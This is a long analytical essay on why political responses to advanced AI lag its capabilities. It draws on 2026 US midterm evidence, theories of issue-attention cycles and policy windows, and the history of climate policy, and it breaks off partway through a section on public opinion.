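# Why Political Debate About Advanced AI Lags Behind Its Technical Progress: Evidence from Climate Policy and Public Attention Cycles

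## What it means for politics to lag behind a technology

Political lag is the delay between a change in the world and the public debate, laws and enforcement that respond to it. Critics have complained of such a lag with many technologies. In the 2020s the complaint focused on advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of a given time and the more capable ones their developers aim to build. The speed of the technology is fairly easy to measure, but the speed of the political response is harder to measure because the result depends a good deal on what one counts.

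Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1 model scored about 143 in December 2024, the same company's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 a year later, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. The points have no natural unit, so it helps to compare these gains with earlier ones. GPT-4, the best model of March 2023, scores 126. The top score therefore rose by about 16 points in the twenty-one months before o1 and by about 20 in the eighteen months after it. Other measures also show rapid gains. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, gave the success rate of AI agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical computer tasks, as 20% in 2025 and 77.3% by April 2026. The evaluation group METR rates tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) restates the finding that the length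 of task AI could manage doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the upward trend is clear.

After the November 2026 US midterm elections for Congress and many governorships, Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI came last among the factors that drove people's votes, at 1%, as reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Leading the Future, a political network with money from Silicon Valley investors, and its rival Public First had the most reason to talk about AI. They spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races but largely kept AI out of their television and digital ads, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Presumably they thought other subjects moved more votes. The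 Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) found that cost of living and taxes were the issues that came up most in congressional ads in September.

Yet in the same election, the side opposing data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Gizmodo's *Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About Than Racism* summarised a Washington Post count in which candidates' websites mentioned AI or data centres in 40% of races. Whether AI was a small or large part of the campaign depends on distinctions that people usually overlook when they talk about "attention".

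### Salience and agendas

Issue salience is how much weight people or politicians give an issue compared with others, which is separate from their opinion about it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which big majorities of voters opposed data centres in their own community. This is consistent with Buchanan's 1%, because a person can dislike a nearby data centre and still vote on the price of groceries.

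How salient AI appears also depends on the question asked. Buchanan's figure concerns what drove the vote. In October, AP-NORC asked adults which issues were among the most important to their vote and let them name many. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% included AI, compared with 85% for the economy. Buchanan's lower figure is probably the better guide to how a politician will behave, since candidates fear an issue that loses them votes more than one that voters agree matters.

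The public, the press and the government each have an agenda, the short list of problems they are attending to at a given time. Pollsters can measure the public's agenda with an open question. Researchers gauge the press's agenda by counting stories, and the government's by counting hearings, speeches and bills. The lists overlap, but they needn't move together. The number of witnesses at AI-related hearings in the US Congress rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, by the count in Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026). But when Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July 2026 to name the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss, AI fell short of the 4% needed to appear on the published list. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) forecast, a year ahead, that AI would be "a major storyline" of the campaign. That was about right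 for journalism, since the *Newsweek* webinar at which Buchanan gave his 1% was titled "The AI Election".

Candidates' ad spending is better evidence of their priorities than the issues they list on their websites, because television ads cost money and have room for only one or two issues. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reported an NPR analysis that found more than $45 million behind political ads mentioning data centres from January to August. That is roughly 1.5% of the almost $3 billion spent on all political ads up to early August, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026), though the two counts cover slightly different periods. Mentions were also rising fast, with NPR counting a handful in January, 62 in June and about 164 in August.

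A count of "AI politics" combines concern about advanced AI with concern about electricity bills, which were the subject of most of the ads. A group supporting the Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin promised that he would "stop AI data centers from making your energy bills skyrocket". One can hold that view without any opinion on what the models can do. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, campaigned instead on a new federal agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

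Voters may not wholly separate their concerns about data centres from their concerns about AI. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued at the *Newsweek* event that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centres, and Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard from voters who felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". Still, a claim that politics lags behind AI ought to specify which part of AI, because American politicians in 2026 were not obviously slow on the electricity bills of data centres.

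### From attention to enforcement

Attention is also only the first stage of a government's response. Proposals follow, then binding rules, then enforcement, and politics can be early at one stage and late at another.

Politicians under the same pressure can respond with very different steps. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both came under attack for being too friendly to data centres. According to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), Abbott endorsed an audit while the state studied the matter, which is attention, whereas Shapiro signed an executive order with new conditions for approving data centres, which is a rule. Local ballot measures differ in a similar way. Voters approved 27 that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, but those that only expressed opposition are not binding.

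Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) noted that by February 2026 a growing number of Democrats had made AI regulation central to their campaigns, while Congress had passed no major AI law. Enforcement can fail even after a law passes. Mamo raised the possibility of rules on layoffs caused by AI, but conceded that they would be hard to enforce because an inspector would have to establish that automation, rather than a bad quarter, caused a layoff. Such a rule would make the law look up to date but might change little.

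Political delay can be divided into recognition lag and decision lag. Recognition lag is the time between a technical development or expert warning and the first sustained official attention to it. Decision lag is the time between that attention and the first binding rule. A country can have a short recognition lag and a very long decision lag, as one might expect if its legislators hold many hearings but pass few laws. The two lags also need different remedies, since better scientific advice might shorten recognition lag but would do little for a parliament that understands the problem and cannot agree on what to do.

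Both definitions use the word "sustained," which is hard to apply. In the Stanford count, the number of witnesses before Congress rose slowly until 2019, stayed low until 2022, jumped in 2023, fell in 2024 and then rose again. If official attention began with the first slow rise rather than the 2023 jump, the recognition lag is shorter and the decision lag is longer.

### Where the clock starts

The starting date matters even more. Suppose that experts warn of a danger in year 0, the first products reach the market in year 6, a parliament opens a standing inquiry in year 7, and it passes a law in year 10. The law is ten years late if we count from the warning, but four years late if we count from the first products. The decision lag is three years either way, so the difference comes entirely from the recognition lag, which is seven years in the first case and one in the second.

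Both starting dates build in an assumption. Choosing the earliest warning relies on hindsight, because people look back for the warnings that came true. Experts also issue warnings that come to nothing, and a government that legislated on every warning as soon as it appeared would pass many useless laws. Starting at the first product assumes that a warning alone never justifies action, which is disputed. For AI, the choice of date can reverse the conclusion. Congress was prompt, at least in calling witnesses, if the lag is measured from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, since the Stanford count jumped that same year. But it was decades late if the lag is measured from when researchers first worried in print about machines more capable than people.

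The end of the lag is also hard to date. Manny Rutinel, a candidate for Congress in Colorado, sponsored a state bill that Curi calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill. People who accept a state law as the first binding rule will say the lag ends when one passes, while those who think only a national law can govern companies that sell everywhere will say it continues until there is one.

### Three readings of the delay

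If some lag remains after all this, it can be read as a failure by officials who had the warnings and the means to act but did not, because their attention went elsewhere or because somebody had an interest in keeping it elsewhere. Nick Penniman, the founder of the reform group Issue One, took this view at the *Newsweek* event. He said that the government was doing too little to prepare for changes in employment and that a gradual approach, one issue at a time, would be too slow. Showing that a lag is a failure takes more than showing a gap in time. One must also show that officials had a sensible option and poor reasons for not taking it.

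The lag could also be a reasonable wait for evidence. Early rules target the dangers people can imagine at the time. According to the Schneier on Security forecast, by October 2025 the fear that AI would be used to manipulate the 2024 US election already seemed "rather quaint", so a legislature that had focused on that fear might have had little to show for it. Mamo, whose candidates had every reason to offer a plan for workers, admitted that he did not think a robust set of answers existed yet. But waiting helps only if the evidence arrives before the harm, and evidence about AI quickly becomes outdated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from early 2026, a METR researcher revisited forecasts made only a month earlier. At the time of those forecasts, the best model measured could complete software tasks that take an engineer about five hours, with a success rate of about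 50%. The older trend pointed to a little under twenty hours by the end of the year. A month later, the researcher's own forecasts already felt "much too conservative". A committee that takes a year to report will find its early evidence even more outdated.

The lag may also be partly an artefact of measurement. Advertising totals, for example, depend on which ads are counted. NPR's $45 million came from data collected by the firm AdImpact, and included any ad that mentioned data centres. AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026), from the same summer, gives $7.6 million, but covers only broadcast ads about data centres. The larger total is about six times the smaller, so a writer could use one to argue that politicians were obsessed with the subject, or the other to argue that they were ignoring it. Measurement can't explain the whole lag, however, because the United States still had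 no major federal AI law by February 2026.

Each of the three readings can be right about a different part of the lag, and evidence about one country or one kind of rule may not apply to another.

### Why climate change is the usual comparison

People who want to know how such a delay turns out usually look to climate change. Climate scientists also warned of damage long before most voters could see any. Action costs identifiable firms and households money now, while the benefits come later and go to everyone. No country can solve the problem alone. A US presidential advisory panel warned about carbon dioxide in 1965, and governments agreed the first binding emission targets in 1997, so researchers have decades of speeches, polls and news stories to study.

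AI is changing much faster than the climate, though. The amount of carbon dioxide in the air changes little in two years, the length of a US Congress, so a government that delayed a climate bill for that long would face much the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that its index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, which would be 28 points per Congress if the rate holds. That is more than the 24-point gap between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

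## Theories of why public problems gain and lose attention

Economists, sociologists and political scientists have tried since the 1970s to explain why publics and governments take up some problems and drop others. They wrote mostly about American domestic affairs such as poverty, oil spills and the federal budget, and none had AI in mind. But each theory explains political delay differently, and so implies a different forecast of how long the delay over AI will last and what might end it.

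### Downs and the issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that Americans' interest in a problem rises suddenly and then fades, often before anyone has solved it. He called this the issue-attention cycle. Concern about pollution had just risen much faster than pollution itself, and Downs wanted to know how long that concern would last.

Downs's cycle has five stages. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but few other people notice. Then comes alarmed discovery, often after dramatic events such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967. People are confident as well as alarmed, because American voters press their leaders to claim that every problem has a solution. In the third stage, the public gradually learns that a real solution would cost a great deal of money and take something away from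 people who benefit from things as they are, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog. Interest declines in the fourth stage as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the subject, and others get bored. By then, another problem is usually in its own discovery stage and attracts attention because it is new. In the final, post-problem stage, the issue gets occasional bursts of attention, while the agencies and programmes that the government set up at the peak mostly carry on. Downs therefore expected the issue to get more attention on average than one the public had never discovered.

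Only some problems go through the cycle, and Downs listed three features they tend to share. One is that the problem harms a minority, usually under 15% of the population, much more than it harms everyone else. Workers who lose their jobs to automation are one such minority, and people who live next to a data centre are another. Nearly every household pays an electricity bill, so on Downs's theory bills should hold the public's attention for longer than layoffs. The gravest harms that researchers fear from advanced AI would also fall on nearly everyone, but nobody is suffering from them yet, so they don't yet keep the problem in voters' minds.

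The arrangements that cause such problems also benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Downs's example was the alliance of car owners and highway lobbies, which gained when fuel taxes could not pay for public transport. AI fits this pattern well because the companies that sell it, their investors and many people who use it at work gain from light rules.

The remaining feature, that the problem is not exciting or has stopped being so, is harder to apply to AI. Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to the theory, quotes Downs's explanation that much of the public consumes news as entertainment. Interest in the causes of the riots fell once the riots were no longer on television every night. New AI models, unlike smog, give reporters a new story every few months. But these stories may cover what a model can do rather than its dangers, and people may get bored of them anyway. AI fits this feature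 least well, so a defender of Downs should look here first for an explanation if attention to AI lasts for years.

For AI, the theory predicts a burst of alarm, promises of quick action, growing awareness of what strict rules would cost, and then a decline in attention with the problem unsolved. The number of witnesses at AI hearings in Congress fell in 2024, which looked like the start of this decline, but the fall did not last. A decade of rising attention with no lasting fall would count against the theory, as would a fall that came before anyone had discussed the cost of acting. Downs did allow for slower cycles, and he expected the environment to hold attention longer than most issues, as the conservative blog Power Line has noted.

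A loss of public interest would be more serious for AI than for the problems Downs described. He thought that conditions were usually far worse before the public discovered a problem than afterwards, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition as examples. AI systems, however, become more capable whether or not the public is paying attention. If interest faded in 2027, the post-problem stage would coincide with the most powerful systems so far, and officials would be supervising them under rules that legislators wrote for weaker ones.

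Downs relied on his impression of American politics and offered no counts. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) counted 2,071 changes to the structure of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as the founding, replacement or abolition of an agency, and sorted them by subject and decade. Almost every subject had at least one clear peak. Environmental policy was the most concentrated, with 67% of its changes in the 1970s and the first years of the 1980s. Natural resources had two peaks, in the 1930s and the 1970s, with a deep trough between them.

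Government activity fell after a peak, as Downs expected, but where Peters and Hogwood could compare the periods before and after the peak decade, it averaged 66% higher afterward. They concede that a government can reorganize its offices without changing what they do, so some of this later activity may have been reshuffling. Still, the figure is a reason to doubt that AI politics would return to its pre-2023 state if attention fell.

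People's opinions about a problem can also stay the same after their attention fades. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* describes how Americans largely stopped naming pollution when pollsters asked about the country's biggest problems. Most hadn't changed their minds, though, and polls that asked directly about the environment and its trade-offs still found support for protecting it.

### Competition for limited space

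Downs explained the decline of an issue mainly by how people react to it. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, put more emphasis on how problems compete for attention in public arenas such as newspapers, television news and legislatures. Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on the number of problems it can handle at once, because a newspaper has limited pages and a committee has limited days for hearings. Unless that capacity grows, one problem can gain attention only if another loses it.

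Problems tend to win attention when advocates can present them as dramatic, when they still seem new, and when they suit the politics of whoever runs the arena. Repetition makes a problem less dramatic, so advocates need new events or a new way to describe it. Attention also spreads from one arena to another. For example, a hearing gives reporters a story, and the story gives other legislators a reason to hold a hearing. *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) reports that this competition makes a few problems very prominent and a few more moderately successful, while an overwhelming number get little notice. Even when attention to an issue reaches a historic peak, the issue can remain minor compared with others, as the paper found for plant biotechnology.

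This theory fits AI's position in 2026 better than Downs's does, because it allows a problem to get much attention in one arena and little in another. AI was prominent in the news that year but decided few votes. The theory also helps to explain why the main concerns about AI keep changing. Fear of AI-made election propaganda gave way to worries about layoffs and electricity bills, and Hilgartner and Bosk expected problems to be redefined repeatedly in this way. AI as a topic may therefore stay in the news for years while attention to any one danger, including the dangers of the most advanced systems, rises and falls.

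If Hilgartner and Bosk are right, coverage of AI should drop when a war or a recession begins, whatever AI companies are doing. Evidence against their theory would be AI and the main issues competing with it all gaining attention while no other subject lost any. This is hard to check in online news, because a website has no fixed number of pages, but debating time in a parliament is limited. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2026) used language models to sort more than 8 million speeches from 28 European parliaments into 21 policy topics, which would let researchers check whether attention to one topic falls as attention to another rises. On a test sample, the large model used to label training examples agreed with human coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another. That is accurate enough to find large shifts, though perhaps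 not small ones. None of the 21 topics is AI, so researchers would have to identify speeches about it separately.

### Policy windows and focusing events

A problem can reach the top of the agenda and still produce no law. John Kingdon, a political scientist who interviewed people working on US health and transport policy in the late 1970s, tried to explain why this happens in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He divided policymaking into three largely separate streams. In the problem stream, statistics, disasters and complaints about existing programmes persuade officials that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists draft and debate proposals, often for years and without a particular crisis to respond to. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) also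 includes events as small as the appointment of a judge in this stream.

A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Policy entrepreneurs, people who put their time and reputation behind a proposal, try to bring these three together by presenting their proposal as the answer to whatever problem has just come up, but they usually fail. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most windows close before anyone has used them, and attention often moves on before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so the solution may have to exist beforehand.

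On this theory, the weak point for AI is probably the supply of proposals, at least on jobs, where Mamo saw no robust answers yet. A shock that came before good proposals existed might lead only to hearings, or it might help pass whatever bill was ready, perhaps one about data centres' electricity use. Proposals on AI also go out of date faster than proposals on health insurance. If drafters define dangerous systems by the abilities of this year's models, the definition may be useless by the time a window opens, but if they wait for better information, they may miss the window. This is a small version of the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easy to steer only before anyone knows its effects.

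Kingdon's theory would be weakened if a legislature passed a major AI law without any visible change in concern or politics, or drafted one from scratch in the weeks after a crisis, but it rarely faces such a test. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, attributes the theory's popularity to concepts flexible enough to fit most situations, and regards the same flexibility as its weakness. Once a law has passed, a writer can nearly always identify a policy window to explain it. A fair test would need a list of windows made in advance, including those that closed without a law.

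A disaster is the most familiar way for a policy window to open. Kingdon used the term focusing event for a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined the idea more precisely, and he called such events "potential" focusing events because many of them change nothing. They must be sudden and fairly rare, and they must either cause harm or suggest greater harm to come. The public and policymakers must also learn of them at about the same time, so that nobody has extra time to shape how they are presented.

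Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) contrasts two American accidents. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 did visible damage and ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over a law on cleaning up spills. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised. An AI accident could resemble either. Television crews could film a city without power but would have little to show of a stolen model. A company that discovers a failure months before telling the public also has time to prepare its account.

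People could also disagree about what such an event means. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's framework as one for ambiguous situations, in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. In a later paper, Birkland examined whether a focusing event really makes an unclear issue clearer or mainly gives advocates better rhetoric. After an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, for example, one senator could demand limits on the most capable models while another demanded faster development of American models for defence.

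### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones started from a pattern in decades of American policy, which they called punctuated equilibrium. Most policies barely change in most years, but occasionally one changes enormously, as when Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, in 1965.

Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, attribute the long periods of stability to negative feedback, which works like a thermostat. When one group gains ground, its opponents organise and push policy back towards where it was. Sudden change comes from positive feedback, in which each step makes the next more likely. For example, politicians talk about an issue because voters seem worried, which makes voters worry more. People who are losing in one institution can also try another. Mississippi's attorney general promoted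 a new legal theory against tobacco companies, other states copied it, and the industry eventually settled for hundreds of billions of dollars.

Institutional friction helps explain why policy barely changes for years and then changes sharply. Passing a law takes votes, time and attention, so officials tolerate a growing mismatch between policy and the world until the pressure to act outweighs the difficulty of acting. Then they make up for years of neglect at once. In the table's invented example, each year brings new reasons to act, scored in points. A responsive government would change its policy by that number of points each year. The slow government makes a routine change of 1 point and lets the rest accumulate, but in any year when the backlog reaches 10 points, it clears all of it.

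| Year | New reasons to act | Slow government's change | Backlog at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

The responsive government's changes range from 1 to 5, while the slow government makes nine changes of 1 and one of 11. A journalist in year 5 would naturally attribute the big reform to that year's events, but the same 5 points of bad news in year 1 would have led to a change of only 1.

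Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, describe the contrast statistically. If governments make only small adjustments, policy this year equals policy last year plus a random amount, or P(t) = P(t−1) + e(t). Many such changes together follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Officials who weighed many indicators of trouble would produce the same curve, because a weighted average of many signals is roughly normal even when the individual signals are not. Jones and Baumgartner argue that real officials give too much weight to a few indicators and neglect others until something forces them to shift their attention. For example, American policymakers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq but treated the matter as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse appeared.

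They then looked at yearly percentage changes in categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. Compared with a bell curve, the distribution had a much taller peak and much fatter tails, meaning more tiny changes and more huge ones. *Explaining Punctuations* extends the series to 2009 and finds a shortage of medium-sized changes. A single budget can show the pattern. Breunig (2006) calculated that the median Danish programme grew by 1.4% from 1985 to 1986, while energy and environment lost more than 20% and foreign affairs and justice gained 13%.

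The shape alone does not prove that friction caused it. Jones and Baumgartner pooled many kinds of spending because each series was short, and a mixture of stable and volatile programmes can have a tall peak and fat tails even if changes in each programme's spending follow their own bell curve. Comparisons between countries are better evidence of friction. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found the same general pattern across countries, and its strength varied with their formal institutions.

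For AI, punctuated equilibrium predicts years of hearings and minor measures, then a large change that few people expected. It predicts smaller and more frequent changes in countries where fewer institutions can block a law. It also predicts that campaigners who fail in Congress will turn to states, courts and towns, much as opponents of data centres did in the local ballot contests of 2026. A steady run of medium-sized federal laws that each kept up with the latest models would be evidence against the theory. Nobody can yet repeat the budget test on AI, because estimating a distribution takes hundreds of observations and AI policy has only a few years of them. The theory also can't predict when the large change will happen.

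### Objections

Downs's stages are easy to identify in hindsight because he let each one last for any length of time and allowed for recurrences at the end. A supporter can therefore call any fall in interest stage four and any later rise a recurrence. Peters and Hogwood also pointed out that Downs left it unclear whether the public realises the cost of solving the problem before or after the government responds. The order matters for AI because it determines whether a regulator already exists when people lose interest.

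Nisbet and Huge report that many researchers also fault Downs for giving no mechanism, neglecting how people define an issue, and overlooking competition between issues. The last criticism is a little unfair, since Downs wrote that newer problems push older ones out of public attention.

Some issues hold public attention longer than theories of attention cycles predict. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) objected in *AIDS in the 1980s* that theories of stages and of arenas mainly describe the first burst of news coverage and explain little about sustained coverage, such as AIDS received. Tobacco is an even harder case because the change looks gradual or sudden depending on how it is measured. American restrictions accumulated over decades, from warning labels in the 1960s and the end of broadcast cigarette advertising in the early 1970s to later bans on smoking in workplaces and restaurants.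 Yet Baumgartner and Jones use the tobacco settlement of 1998, which required large payments from the companies, as an example of dramatic change. AI could follow the gradual pattern, in which case many modest rules would shrink the lag without a disaster.

It is also unclear how far the theories apply outside the United States. Downs linked the euphoria of his second stage to American optimism and thought that older cultures expected less of politics. AI companies sell in many countries, so a European regulator could keep making rules for American models after American voters had lost interest.

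### Where the theories disagree about AI

Suppose that American news coverage of AI halves in 2027 and Congress passes no major AI law that year. Downs would infer that the public had learned what strict rules would cost and preferred to think about something else. If so, support for action should be weakest among people who know the cost. Hilgartner and Bosk would ask which other problems were competing for coverage. If a recession had begun in the month coverage fell and opinions of AI had stayed the same, competition would be the better explanation, and AI could regain attention as soon as the recession ended. Kingdon would ask whether anyone had a finished bill that enough members of Congress could accept. In Baumgartner and Jones's theory, pressure for change could still be building even though nothing appeared to be happening.

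The theories also differ on how much effect a serious accident would have. Kingdon and Birkland argue that a single event can have a large effect if the damage is visible and a proposal is ready. In punctuated equilibrium theory, the effect depends more on how much pressure has already built up, so a minor accident after a long delay might bring about more change than a much worse one early on. Case studies could help distinguish between these views by comparing the size of an event with the size of the response.

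Advocates of rules for advanced AI who accept Downs's theory have a reason to found an agency while the public is alarmed, since the agency will probably outlast the alarm. Under Kingdon's theory, they have a reason to draft bills in quiet years, but this plan depends on the problem staying roughly the same until a bill can pass. Oil tankers changed little during the fourteen-year deadlock that the Exxon Valdez spill ended, whereas an AI bill drafted fourteen years before the end of 2026 would predate every GPT model.

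## The historical record of climate change: warnings, attention and delay

Climate change is the best-documented case on which to check these theories.

### From the first warnings to the reversals of 2026

DeSmog's *Revealed* (2024) dates the first known presidential briefing on climate change to 13 January 1965. A memo to Lyndon Johnson that day listed the effects of carbon dioxide on climate among the pollution topics his scientific advisers were considering. The President's Science Advisory Committee released its report, *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), that November. According to Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later*, the report warned that burning fossil fuels would "almost certainly cause significant changes" and might alter the climate in ways that no single country could control.

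The warning was easy to miss because it was a 23-page appendix to a 317-page report. Climate Files' *1965 President's Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* lists sewage, soil contamination and farm waste among the report's other subjects, along with a proposal for special taxes on polluters. In his statement on the report, archived by The American Presidency Project, Johnson promised more and better scientists to work on pollution.

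In 1979, a National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Official attention became continuous in 1988. That June, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% sure the warming was real and not a natural fluctuation. Later that year, two United Nations bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has reviewed the science for governments ever since.

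Governments signed a climate convention in 1992. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026) notes that the convention aimed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate but gave no means or timetable for doing so. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries and came into force in 2005. The United States signed but never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country chose its own target, with no strong penalty for missing it.

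The United States set its first national limits on greenhouse gases from cars in 2010. In August 2022, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, a $369 billion package. CU Boulder's *Why does climate policy lag science?* says the act aimed to cut emissions by 40% by 2030. The act mostly paid people and companies to use cleaner technology and set no national cap on emissions.

Much of this has since been reversed. President Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026, and that month Trump also ordered the country out of the 1992 convention. In February, the Environmental Protection Agency revoked the limits on cars and the legal finding behind them. Grist describes the 2022 law as mostly repealed. Press Gazette's *Record opposition to climate action in UK national newspapers in 2025* reports that Britain's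 Conservative Party, which had put the target of net zero emissions by 2050 into law in 2019, rejected it in 2025.

If sustained official attention began in 1988, the recognition lag was 23 years counting from the 1965 report, or 9 years counting from the 1979 Charney report. The decision lag starts in 1988 in both cases, so its length depends on which rule is counted as its end.

| Rule that ends the delay | Decision lag from 1988 | Whole delay from 1965 | Whole delay from 1979 |
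|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's carbon tax, 1990 | 2 years | 25 years | 11 years |
| Kyoto Protocol agreed, 1997 | 9 years | 32 years | 18 years |
| Kyoto Protocol in force, 2005 | 17 years | 40 years | 26 years |
| US limits on cars, 2010 | 22 years | 45 years | 31 years |
| US climate law, 2022 | 34 years | 57 years | 43 years |

The total delay can be anywhere from 11 to 57 years. Finland lost most of its time before 1988, while the United States lost at least as much time after 1988 as before it if the count starts in 1979. A White House report arguably counts as official attention, in which case the United States had almost no recognition lag and nearly all of its delay was a failure to decide.

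### How much attention climate change received

Climate change has rarely taken up much of the news. In *Climate change coverage* (2013), Schäfer reports that it averaged 0.62% of articles in newspapers from 27 countries between 1996 and 2010. In most of those countries, coverage rose steeply in 2006 and 2007 and stayed high until the end of 2009. For *Climate change in news media across the globe* (2021), Hase, Mahl and colleagues collected 71,674 articles from ten countries between 2006 and 2018 and found considerable attention but no upward trend.

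Their data stop just before media coverage reached its highest peak, in 2021. The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder follows 131 newspapers and broadcasters in 59 countries. Its report, *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025), ranks 2021 first for amount of coverage among the 22 years since 2004, with 2007 fifth and 2009 sixth.

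Media coverage of climate change has since fallen. CU Boulder's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026) reports that coverage was 14% lower in 2025 than in 2024 and 38% below its 2021 peak, even though 2025 was the third-warmest year on record and a heatwave killed more than 24,000 people in Europe. MeCCO's *Windfall war profits* (2026) found that coverage fell a further 25% in the first eight months of 2026, compared with the same months of 2025. The decline was steeper on American network television. *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change in 2025*, by Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the news, counted 8 hours and 25 minutes of climate coverage on ABC, CBS and NBC in 2025, down from 23 hours in 2022.

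Disasters still increase coverage of climate change, at least nearby. In August 2026, during a severe drought in Europe, coverage in the European Union was 33% higher than a year earlier, while in North America it was 3% lower. American television coverage rose by 168% in January 2025, when fires destroyed parts of Los Angeles. But Trump took office in the same month and began to undo climate policy, so it is hard to say how much of the rise was due to the fires.

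Politicians' attention peaked at about the same time as the first big wave of news. Guber, Bohr and Dunlap (2020), in *'Time to Wake Up'*, searched speeches in the US Congress from 1996 to 2015 for the terms "climate change", "global warming" and "greenhouse gas". They kept the 2,727 speeches that used such terms at least twice, to exclude passing mentions. Speeches were most frequent from 2007 to 2009, and the busiest week was in June 2008, when the Senate debated a bill to cap emissions. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island gave 139 of the speeches. After he began a weekly series in April 2012, he gave 32% of those by Senate Democrats, so a count of speeches can overstate how many politicians care.

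The share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about climate change rose from about 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% by 2010, according to Gallup polls cited in Drexel University's *Study Predicts Public Opinion on Climate Change*.

Several researchers have compared this record with Downs's issue-attention cycle. *Constructing climate change* applied the cycle to a decade of stories in five American newspapers and found three phases, which differed in whom reporters quoted and how they framed the problem. American coverage of market and technological remedies shrank and became more negative between 2007 and 2011, as Downs would expect once people learn what a solution costs. The geographer Mike Hulme turned to Downs again after Sky News downgraded a daily climate programme that had lasted only a year. In *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?*, Hulme wondered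 whether the cost of living and the war in Ukraine had displaced climate change, an explanation closer to Hilgartner and Bosk's account of competition between problems. Grist suggests that the 2022 law may have made the problem seem less urgent.

Downs's theory fits the longer period only moderately well. Attention came back after 2009 and reached a higher peak, which his theory allows but does not predict. He was right that a problem keeps some public attention once it has been discovered, since even 2025 had more coverage than 12 of the other 21 years in MeCCO's series. He also expected programmes founded at the height of concern to continue afterwards, but the main American one lost most of its provisions within three years.

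### What moved public concern

Pollsters ask about climate change irregularly and in different words, which makes it hard to see why concern rises and falls. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index covering 2002 to 2010. They built it from changes in the answers to the same question, so if one pollster's figure goes from 30% to 36%, it counts as a rise of a fifth, whatever level another pollster's wording produces. They then tested whether the index moved with extreme weather, scientific information, news coverage, campaigning, the economy and cues from politicians.

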